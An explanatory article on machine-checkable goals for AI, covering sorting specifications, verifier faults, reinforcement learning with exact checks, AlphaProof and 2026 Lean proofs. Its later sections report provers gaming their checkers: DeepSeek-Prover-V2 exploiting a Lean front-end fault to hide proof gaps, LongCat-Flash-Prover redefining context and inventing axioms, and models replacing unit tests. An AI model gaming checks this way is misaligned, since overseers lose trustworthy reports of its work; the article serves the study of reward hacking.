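# Machine-Checkable Goals for AI: What They Guarantee and What They Leave Out

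## Machine-checkable goals and what they are traded against

A machine-checkable goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a goal stated so exactly that an ordinary computer program can decide whether a result meets it. "This proof is valid" can be such a goal, and so can "this function returns the right answer on these fifty inputs". Much of what people want from AI systems is not stated this exactly. For example, it takes a person, or a model that has learned from people's judgements, to tell whether a proof is clear or a room is tidy. Designers choose between the two kinds of goal both when they train a system and when they decide whether to accept its output.

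Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers. They could state the goal as "for every list, the function returns the same numbers in increasing order", which a program can check. They could also state it as "write good sorting code", meaning code that is correct, fast enough for the job, sparing with memory, and clear enough for a colleague to change next year. The second goal is closer to what most people asking for the code would want, but no program can decide whether it has been met. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an introduction to the mathematics of giving goals to AI systems, lists two criteria for judging a language used to state goals: how much it can express and how intuitive people find it. A formal language usually gives up some of both to make goals checkable by a program.

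The vocabulary for such goals comes mostly from formal verification, the field of computer science that proves programs correct. A predicate is a condition that is either true or false of a given object, such as "this list is sorted". A specification states in a formal language what a result must satisfy, and usually combines several predicates. The checker is the program that decides whether a result satisfies the specification. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the checker's "yes" to be reliable. It includes the checker's own code and normally the compiler, operating system and hardware. A specification is faithful if it means what its author intended. No program can determine that alone, because the intention is in the author's head. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a survey of ways to turn requests into checkable statements, concludes that the user is the only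 authority on whether a specification is right.

A learned judge is a trained model that scores results. The term covers reward models, which developers often train on people's preferences between answers, and language models that grade another model's work. It also covers visual success detectors, which estimate from camera images whether a robot has done its task.

### A sorting function and its specifications

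A list is in order if no number in it is larger than the number after it. If a specification requires only that a function's output be in order for every input, a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. An empty list has no neighbouring numbers that could be out of order, so a checker that accepts the function is correct. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* gives another version, in which a loop overwrites the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end. The array is then in order, but the original data are gone.

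The obvious repair is to require the same numbers in the output as in the input. Even that needs care. F*'s *Case Study* of quicksort, in the documentation of a programming language built for proofs, uses the condition that a number occurs in the output exactly when it occurs in the input, and warns that this is a little weak for lists with repeats. Given [2, 1, 2], the outputs [1, 2] and [1, 1, 2] both pass. Counting closes the gap: each number must occur in the output as many times as in the input, which makes the output a rearrangement, or permutation, of the input. The specification of a sorting function *f* is then:

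for every list *l*, *f*(*l*) is in order and *f*(*l*) is a permutation of *l*.

*Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses this definition in Rocq, a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs people write in it), and its correctness proof has the same two parts. For any list of plain numbers, only one output meets all the conditions, so a check over all inputs would catch both tricks.

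The specification leaves the method open, though. A function that tries every rearrangement of its input until it reaches one in order satisfies it, and a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion rearrangements. The specification also doesn't limit memory use or require readable code. If the items are records instead of bare numbers, someone who sorts customers by city may expect two customers from the same city to keep their earlier order. This property, called stability, needs a further and more complicated condition. A designer can add stability or an upper limit on the number of comparisons, since both are predicates. Readability has only rough stand-ins, such as a limit on the length of a function.

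People also miss mistakes of this type when they are looking for them. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote for a function returning the elements common to two arrays. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays and the result to have no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it, because it does not require the result to include every element the arrays share. An automated measure caught the error by altering the known correct outputs for a set of inputs and counting how many of the altered outputs the specification rejected.

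### Tests and proofs

There are two ways to check a program against a specification. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and checks each output against the specification. A proof shows, by reasoning about the program's text, that the specification holds for every input. The difference is large even for small tasks. There are about 10^96 different lists of ten 32-bit integers, so tests can only sample them.

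TimSort, long the standard sorting method in Java and Python, had a fault that testing on sample inputs missed for years. *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) describes how an attempt to prove the Java version correct revealed it. TimSort finds stretches of the input that are already in order and keeps their lengths on a stack, merging stretches so that each is longer than the next two together. That rule keeps the stack short, and the programmers chose the stack's size on the assumption that the rule always held. But the code restored the rule only near the top of the stack. With the lengths 120, 80, 25, 20, 30, it merges 25 and 20, finds that 80 exceeds 45 + 30, and stops, although 120 is now less than 80 + 45. On specially built inputs these violations add up, and at 67,108,864 elements TimSort needed 41 places on a stack of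 40 and crashed. The maintainers had earlier responded to a bug report by raising one of the stack sizes from 19 to 24, which did not fix the cause.

The group then repaired the code and proved that the new version always finishes without crashing. A proof covers every input, but only for the properties somebody wrote down, and this one did not show that the output is in order or that it is a permutation of the input.

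A proof also holds only within its assumptions. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeated halving, that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in his book *Programming Pearls*. The program found the midpoint of a range by adding the two ends and halving the sum. This is correct for mathematical integers, but a 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2^31 − 1. On arrays of about a billion elements, the sum can pass that limit and turn negative, making the program fail. Bloch's own version in the Java library had the same bug for about nine years, and he notes that it also affects mergesort.

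### Three places where a check can fail

A passed check can mislead because the checker accepted something it should have rejected, because the specification does not match what was intended, or because the facts given to the checker were wrong.

The empty-list sort is a case of an unfaithful specification, because the checker worked but the author had left out a requirement. Bentley's midpoint is a case of wrong facts, because the proof assumed arithmetic that the machine did not have. In robotics, the facts usually come from a labelling function, which turns sensor readings into true-or-false statements such as "the cup is on the table". If it misreads the picture, a flawless checker can pass a failed task. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a faulty checker, the proof assistant Lean, in which a bug let a very short text pass as a proof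 of this famously hard theorem.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives some idea of how failures divide among the three. The study found 16 bugs in three systems that keep data consistent across several machines and whose developers had proved them correct. Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool pass an incorrect program. Two were in specifications. To demonstrate one of these, the researchers changed seven lines of a server so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew of the gap and had not set out to prove that property. The other 11 bugs were in the thin layer that connects the proved code to the network, the disk and the rest of the machine. The proofs relied on false assumptions about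 this layer, for instance that a single read returns a client's whole request.

In more than eight months of searching, the group found no bugs in the proved protocols themselves, which are notoriously hard to get right. Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes are too few to estimate how often such bugs occur. The study also left out the operating system and the core of the verifier, so it may undercount faults in the trusted base.

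A later experiment on AI-written code had a similar result. Ten AI agents wrote a compression program in Lean and proved that, for files under a gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then attacked the program with 105 million automatically varied runs. The agent found no memory fault in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base, and a crash in the archive reader, for which nobody had written a specification.

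A learned judge needs no specification, so it can assess qualities that the sorting specification leaves out. A language model can often give a sensible answer about whether a function is readable, for example. But when it goes wrong, there is no short list of places to inspect. It can wrongly accept or reject any result, and people can only measure its reliability on examples. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, calls the soundness of such a judge "empirical rather than guaranteed".

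*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Another learned judge, a reward model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Programs can also be too strict. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently.

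### Why exact checks suit training

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and the training process adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. For language models the reward can come from a learned judge, or from a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check; Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, treats the two as separate branches of the craft. Gupta and Joshi set out the usual procedure with a program. The model writes several answers to one problem, the checker gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and the training process compares each answer with its group:

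advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two answers out of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the model shifts towards the right ones. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

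Every one of those answers has to be checked, and a program can do this cheaply, without human labelling. It also gives the same answer the same reward each time, so a difference in reward reflects a difference between answers. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes the stronger claim that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

An exact check also stays the same while the system improves. A learned judge can become less accurate even if it doesn't change, because the results it sees drift away from those it learned from. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models and 17% from strong ones. This was measured outside reinforcement learning, but training can produce a similar gap. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained one model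 against GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap judge. The judge's scores rose sharply, while those of a reference panel of stronger models rose much less and then levelled off. Using a more accurate judge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the designer wanted the reward to measure. Exact checks do not rule it out. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a system that earns its reward for passing unit tests by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. The harm an error does in training seems to depend less on how often it occurs than on whether the system can learn to trigger it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model whose rewards were reversed on 40% of questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. In another, researchers planted a single fault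 in a rule-based checker so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the sound checker. The order-only specification for sorting can be exploited in a similar way, since returning an empty list earns full reward on every input.

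## AlphaProof: training on proofs that a program checks

In mathematics, an exact check can cover most of what people ask for. A competition examiner wants a complete and correct proof, and a proof assistant can check whether a proof is both. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems by trial and error, with rewards from the proof assistant Lean rather than from a person or a model trained to judge proofs. In July 2024, it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students.

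### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and their proofs. A very small theorem takes two lines:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h; simp [h]
```

The first line names the theorem "swap" and states that for all propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. The second line is the proof, which consists of two tactics, commands that each move the proof forward a step. While someone writes a proof, Lean displays the proof state, meaning the facts they can use and the goals they still have to prove. The tactic `intro P Q h` takes "P and Q" as a known fact named h, leaving "Q and P" as the goal. The tactic `simp [h]` uses h to simplify that goal until there is nothing left to prove.

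Tactics build a proof term, a single object that contains the whole argument, and people can also write the term by hand. For this theorem it can be `fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`, a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean treats every statement as a type, just as "whole number" and "text" are types in other programming languages, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small part of the program, confirms that the object has the right type. If the function returned the two proofs in their original order, it would show only that "P and Q" implies "P and Q", and Lean would reject it as a proof of this theorem.

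This design keeps the trusted base small. Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, contains tactics that automate complicated work. A mistake in one of them cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the term it produces. The result still depends on the kernel having no faults and on the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof, of which three are standard. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which lets a person leave a gap in a proof, so anyone who relies on a Lean proof has to make sure that no gaps remain.

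### Eighty million practice problems

AlphaProof combines a neural network, which suggests tactics, with a search that tries them out in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network learned in stages. It first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of code and mathematics. The group excluded Lean code so that the network could not memorize formal proofs of the problems they would later test it on. The network then learned from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a human author had used next.

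Up to this point the network was imitating people. To improve further by trial and error, it needed problems to try. AlphaZero, the earlier Google DeepMind system on which the group modelled AlphaProof, learned Go and chess by playing against itself, always from the game's standard starting position. Mathematics has no such starting position, and people had written far too few problems in Lean. The group therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems from ordinary text into Lean, which is called autoformalization. They began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. To get more examples, they had the model translate problems that experts had already translated, and AlphaProof tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. When it succeeded, the group added the model's translation to the training data, which eventually grew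 to about 70,000 examples.

About one million problems became about 80 million Lean statements because the model translated each problem in several ways and the group repeated the translation as the model improved. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof then used for its main reinforcement learning.

Many of the translations were unfaithful, but this did little harm in training. Suppose a textbook exercise is to prove that *n*² is greater than *n* for every whole number *n* above 1, and the translation leaves out "above 1". The Lean statement is now false, since 1² is not greater than 1. AlphaProof cannot prove it but can disprove it with the counterexample *n* = 1, which is also practice in writing Lean proofs. The training software randomly told AlphaProof to prove or disprove each statement, so false statements were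 as usable as true ones. Lean correctly checked each proof against the statement as written, and the reward did not depend on the exercise's original meaning. The main drawback of a bad translation was that computing time went to a problem other than the intended one.

### The search and the reward

A search starts from the statement and grows a tree, in which each node is a proof state and each branch is a tactic that leads to another state. The network reads a state and produces two things: some tactics worth trying, and an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs. Lean runs the tactics, and the search drops those that fail. It then follows the tactic with the highest score, which is roughly

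score = γ^(*s* − 1) + *c* · *p* · √*N* / (*n* + 1).

*s* is the estimated number of steps left, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and *p* is the probability the network gives the tactic. *N* counts how often the search has tried any tactic from this state, and *n* counts how often it has tried this one. *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is large for tactics that seem to leave few steps, and the second is large for tactics that have a high probability but that the search has rarely tried.

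AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it uses. A 12-tactic proof that never splits its goal totals −12, and a shorter one scores higher. Some tactics split a goal into parts, such as proving "P and Q" by proving P and then Q. After a split, only the longest part counts toward the total. If one part takes three tactics and the other seven, the total from that point is −7 rather than −10, which encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

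The reward of −1 per tactic includes no bonus for success and only makes AlphaProof prefer shorter proofs. Success affects training because only proofs and disproofs verified by Lean's kernel go into the training data. The network learns to reproduce the tactics in these proofs and to predict how many steps remained at each point.

The group had to take care to keep this check exact. To let AlphaProof work on one goal at a time, the training environment temporarily closed the other goals with a hidden axiom that proves anything. It used a second hidden axiom to turn a statement into its opposite, and that axiom leads to a contradiction if applied freely. If AlphaProof had learned to call either axiom, it could have "proved" every statement. The group restricted access to both, then ran each finished proof through the standard version of Lean, with a command that confirms the proof relies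 only on the three standard axioms.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The competition's judges gave points only for solving the problems that the organizers had set, so the Lean statements had to be faithful. With a wrong translation, AlphaProof could have produced a flawless proof of a different problem. The translator was not reliable enough for the competition. A panel of about three Lean experts accepted its translations of 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. It reached 81.3% on Olympiad algebra but only 33.3% on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

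Human experts therefore translated the problems by hand as soon as the organizers released them, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The group had consulted the judges, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems. The experts could not translate Problem 5, on combinatorics, on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. People who could read both versions still had to confirm that those translations were correct. Google DeepMind was also testing a system that reasoned in ordinary language, which needs no translation but produces proofs that Lean cannot check.

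Four of the five problems AlphaProof attempted required an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that ...". Gemini generated 500 candidate answers to each, and the right answer was always among them. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

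AlphaProof then trained further on the problems themselves. Gemini wrote variants of each one, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps, and the most promising variants served as examples for writing more. This produced hundreds of thousands of variants of a single problem. AlphaProof trained on them and on the original until it found a proof. Such training at test time depends on a checker that needs no answer key, since nobody had solved the variants beforehand.

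Each of the three solutions took two to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the year. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the four proofs by the official rules and gave them all full marks. The total was 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

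Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on larger sets of past problems, with 258 from Olympiads, excluding geometry, and 189 from the Putnam. Experts had translated these problems by hand.

| Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
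| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants added about 15 percentage points to the best result from search on the Olympiad problems and about 17 on the Putnam problems. But the longest training runs used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest searches, so some of the gain may be due to the extra computing rather than the variants. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory but 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

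### What the reward left out

The Olympiad suits a checkable goal unusually well, because its markers look for a correct proof of a statement that somebody else has chosen. Mathematicians also want a proof to help them understand why the theorem is true, but AlphaProof's reward had no term for this. The reward favored proofs with fewer tactics, so it ranked a single opaque tactic above ten steps that a student could follow. In the two-line theorem above, for example, `simp [h]` finishes the proof without showing the reader how.

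The reward did not measure insight either. Gowers was very impressed that the program had found what he called a "non-obvious construction", but a dull proof with the same number of steps would have earned the same reward. Nor did the reward cover the choice of what to prove. People had written the original problems, and the training software gave priority to those it rated as "interesting", meaning new problems and problems that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not on others. That is a sensible way to pick exercises, but it doesn't measure whether a mathematician would care about the result. Hubert and colleagues list building new theories as a further step, and describe mathematical taste and beauty as an open research question.

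A more practical limit was that the library, Mathlib, then lacked many concepts from Olympiad geometry, such as the circle inscribed in a triangle. The group often could not even state geometry problems in Lean, so they used AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem.

### Rewarding single steps

An all-or-nothing reward works poorly when a system rarely finds a proof. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, there is a 92% chance that eight attempts will all fail, and the model then learns nothing from comparing them. The reward is also the same whether an attempt went wrong in its first line or its last. AlphaProof got around this partly by using more computing power, both to search longer on problems it had failed and to practise on easier variants.

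Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, make use of the fact that Lean reports more than a yes or a no. When a proof fails, Lean also identifies the tactics that caused errors. Kim and Yun gave a score to every tactic:

- 1 if the whole proof is valid;
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error;
- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it.

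Tactics after the first error get the lower score even if Lean reports no errors in them, because they build on a broken step. Kim and Yun reduced each score by the fraction of the group's attempts that had succeeded. They added the result to the ordinary advantage of the whole proof, but only at each tactic's first token, which usually determines the kind of step.

Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed, and one of the failures has five tactics with the first error in the third. Every token of that failed proof gets the ordinary advantage of about −0.58. The first two tactics get a further −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30, and the last three get −0.35. The difference is slight, and training still discourages sound steps in a failed proof. The tactic scores matter more when all eight attempts fail. The ordinary advantage is then zero, but the sound steps get −0.05 and the others −0.1, so the model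 still gets a training signal.

The gains were modest. Kim and Yun tested the method on models with 7 billion parameters that write a whole proof at once. With 64 attempts per problem, the share of problems one model solved rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems in Lean, while training with the whole-proof reward alone added 1.2 points. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, its share fell from 19.1% to 19.0%. A second model improved by less than a point on each set. When trained on step scores without the whole-proof reward, the first model barely improved on miniF2F, reaching 56.8%, and fell to 17.9% on ProofNet.

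One likely reason is that Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps prove the goal, so it accepts a tactic that derives a true but useless fact. A model trained to score single steps could try to estimate how promising they are, but Kim and Yun did not compare their method with one, because training it takes large sets of labelled steps that do not yet exist for Lean.

Checking also takes time, and the time limit becomes part of the goal. Kim and Yun allowed 15 seconds per proof. Results were worst when they allowed only 5, because even fairly simple proofs often ran out of time and counted as failures.

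This burden is a reason to let a learned judge do some of the checking. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), researchers trained a prover with rewards that came partly from a model predicting Lean's verdict, while Lean checked about 43% of the cases. The prover solved more problems on its first attempt than before. The share it solved within 32 attempts barely changed, from 72.8% to 72.4%, whereas training with Lean alone lowered that share. A good predictor could therefore replace part of the checking, but weaker predictors became unreliable as training went on. By step 250, the false-positive rate, normally the share of invalid proofs that a judge accepts, had reached 74.1% for one and 99.6% for another, which is consistent with reward hacking.

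### The large proofs of autumn 2026

AlphaProof was trained specifically for competition problems, but two years later general-purpose models were writing Lean proofs of some of the hardest theorems in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and people expected a Lean version to take years. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote one in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. People guided the mathematics only by occasionally telling the agents which part to do next. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and they succeeded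 once they shared a map of which theorems depended on which. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has no gaps marked `sorry` and relies only on the three standard axioms.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has led a project to do the same since 2024, compiled the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thinks the code "adds nothing" to the mathematics, since hardly anyone doubted Wiles's proof, but shows how soon people may be able to check new research as it appears. Mathlib cannot accept the code in its current form. Its reviewers have a long queue and are reluctant to review code written by AI.

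In October the company Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under human direction wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work uncovered many small errors in the published arguments and, more seriously, 34 places where the Lean proof had to depart from them.

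On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that had been open since 1859 and bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He made the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that these checks do not explain the proof. Alpöge released no version for human readers because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

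## Theorem provers that found faults in their checkers

The large Lean proofs of 2026 can be trusted only if Lean rejects bad proofs, and it has several times accepted bad proofs from AI systems. Three cases are well documented. In 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote proofs with a gap that a fault in Lean hid. In early 2026, LongCat-Flash-Prover, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, tampered with the text around the theorems it had to prove. In July 2026, a false disproof of a famous conjecture passed Lean's kernel itself.

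### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the hidden gap

DeepSeek trained a large prover with 671 billion parameters and a small one with 7 billion. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward given only when Lean accepts the proof. Ren, Shao and colleagues reported that the large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems written in Lean, and that the small model solved another 13. Under the heading "Skill Discovery", they noted that the small model often used theorems about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and suggested that this technique explained its success.

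In several of these proofs, the technique helped hide a gap. Lean has a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that would prove the current goal. If it finds none, it prints suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`, and Lean warns that the proof is incomplete. The warning comes from the front end, the part of Lean that reads the text, runs the tactics and prints messages. In the version that DeepSeek used, a complication in the types made the front end drop the warning, any later errors and the theorem itself, so the theorem never reached the kernel. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover, said that prover's checking program relied on Lean's messages and that the new one probably did too. Such a program finds no error or warning and counts the proof as valid.

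Outsiders noticed the problem within a day. Jiang (2025) had started a thread about the model, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on the Lean community's public forum. A reader there pointed out that both Putnam proofs in the paper's appendix used the search tactic and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Volunteers then rechecked DeepSeek's 439 published proofs for miniF2F and found one more false proof. Thomas Zhu, who did much of the testing, first thought the model had found the fault by accident. He changed his mind because the small model introduced cardinal numbers "completely out of the blue", and these helped trigger the fault.

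Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reviewed the checks that DeepSeek could have used. Compiling the proofs would not have revealed the gap. The tool lean4checker, which runs finished proofs through the kernel again, would not have revealed it on its own either, because Lean had stored no finished proof for it to run. The command that lists a theorem's axioms, which Google DeepMind had used for AlphaProof, would have revealed the gap, but only by showing that Lean had no such theorem.

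The large model's PutnamBench count did change, but not because of the front-end fault. All 49 proofs passed when George Tsoukalas, who runs the benchmark's leaderboard, put them through SafeVerify, a stricter checker. While reading them, he found mistakes in two of the benchmark's formal statements that made them much too easy to prove. With the statements corrected, the count was 47 of 657, which *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) still lists. The front-end fault instead undermined the results on the 13 extra problems. In a mid-2025 revision of its paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the small model had used the fault to pass several Putnam problems. DeepSeek also removed the false miniF2F proof and lowered the large model's score on that set by one, which suggests that the large model had exploited the fault as well.

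*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) later measured how much such proofs could inflate a score. Bodla and Yang ran the small model on PutnamBench with a newer version of Lean, which kept the incomplete theorems but listed the gap among their axioms. A routine check, which compiled each proof and looked for `sorry`, still accepted them. With 128 independent attempts per problem, the model appeared to solve 18 problems, but only 10 of the proofs were complete. When a search procedure used Lean's results to guide the same number of attempts, the model appeared to solve 44, but only 25 of the proofs were complete. The search more than doubled both real and false solutions, so the false share stayed at about 43%. The same audit found no such proofs from two other provers.

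These numbers are small by current standards. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that by August 2026 the company's system had proved all 672 problems then in the benchmark.

### LongCat-Flash-Prover and the editable context

The model could have used the front-end fault to "prove" almost any theorem, and Rute wondered on the forum why it had not done so more often. Another participant guessed that DeepSeek had not trained the model long enough for this behavior to become dominant. Similar behavior became dominant during the training of LongCat-Flash-Prover, which has 560 billion parameters.

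*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two checks behind the model's reward. Lean had to compile the model's text without errors or gaps, and the theorem in that text had to match the one in the problem. The model could edit everything around the theorem, for example to add the helper theorems and definitions that a long proof often needs. But the meaning of a theorem depends on the definitions that come before it. A year earlier, a participant in Jiang's thread had shown the danger by redefining the square-root sign so that √*x* means *x*. The theorem "√2 = 2" then has a one-word proof, although its text has not changed. The kernel is right to accept the proof because, under the new definition, the theorem means that 2 equals 2.

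Around step 80 of training, the share of attempts that passed rose sharply. The group found that the model was exploiting the editable context. They wrote a program that parses the Lean text and looks for tampering, such as altered conditions or axioms the model had made up. They added it to the reward and resumed training from step 80. They then had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems and applied the checks one after another.

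| Proofs that pass | Exploiting model (step 100) | Model trained on the repaired reward (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's compiler | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| and the comparison of the theorem's text | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| and the stricter check for tampering | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The exploiting model scored 29 percentage points higher than the other version on the two original checks but 21 points lower on the stricter one. Anyone who used the flawed score to choose between the two versions would therefore have picked the one with fewer valid proofs. Comparing the theorem's text eliminated only four of the exploiting model's proofs, whereas the stricter check rejected 713 of the remaining 999.

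The arithmetic of reinforcement learning helps explain why such a habit can spread so fast. DeepSeek's training compared 32 attempts at each problem, and Meituan's method builds on the same kind of group comparison. If half of the 32 attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is about 5.6. On a problem that the model cannot solve without cheating, the first attempt to exploit the checker is likely to be the only one that passes, so training strongly reinforces it. The exploit then works on other problems too, unlike a genuine proof, which usually solves only one.

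The effect on the model's real ability is less clear. The group did not report the model's score on the stricter check at step 80, so the exploiting version may have become worse at mathematics or may only have stopped writing genuine proofs for problems it could solve. The repair was also incomplete. After 16 steps on the new reward, 203 of the 702 proofs that passed the original checks still failed the stricter one. Some of these may reflect habits from before step 80, and others may be genuine proofs that the new program wrongly rejects. The 48.7% score comes from the check the model was training against, so any loophole left in that check would inflate it.

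Meituan's researchers noticed the problem because the pass rate jumped. An exploit like DeepSeek's, which works on a few problems in a hundred, barely changes the average pass rate. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of errors in Lean evaluations, therefore recommends using the strictest available check in the reward as well as in the final test. One such check is comparator, a tool from the Lean community that accepts only a short list of axioms and rejects tactics that bypass the kernel by using compiled code.

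### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The two faults described so far were outside the kernel. The DeepSeek proofs never reached the kernel, and with the square root redefined, the statement the kernel checked was true. The fault that became known in July 2026 was in the kernel itself.

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. It had no gaps marked `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a fault in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of "false", the statement that is never true. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same fault could have been used to "prove" any theorem. De Moura (2026),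 in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that the developers had a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. Leonardo de Moura created Lean and is chief architect of the Lean FRO, the organization that develops it.

The fault concerned types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. To handle such a type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary one. If none of the original type's parts used a parameter, the kernel left that parameter out of the auxiliary type and so never checked that it made sense. Lean's front end does check such parameters, so only a program that bypassed the front end and sent definitions directly to the kernel could trigger the fault.

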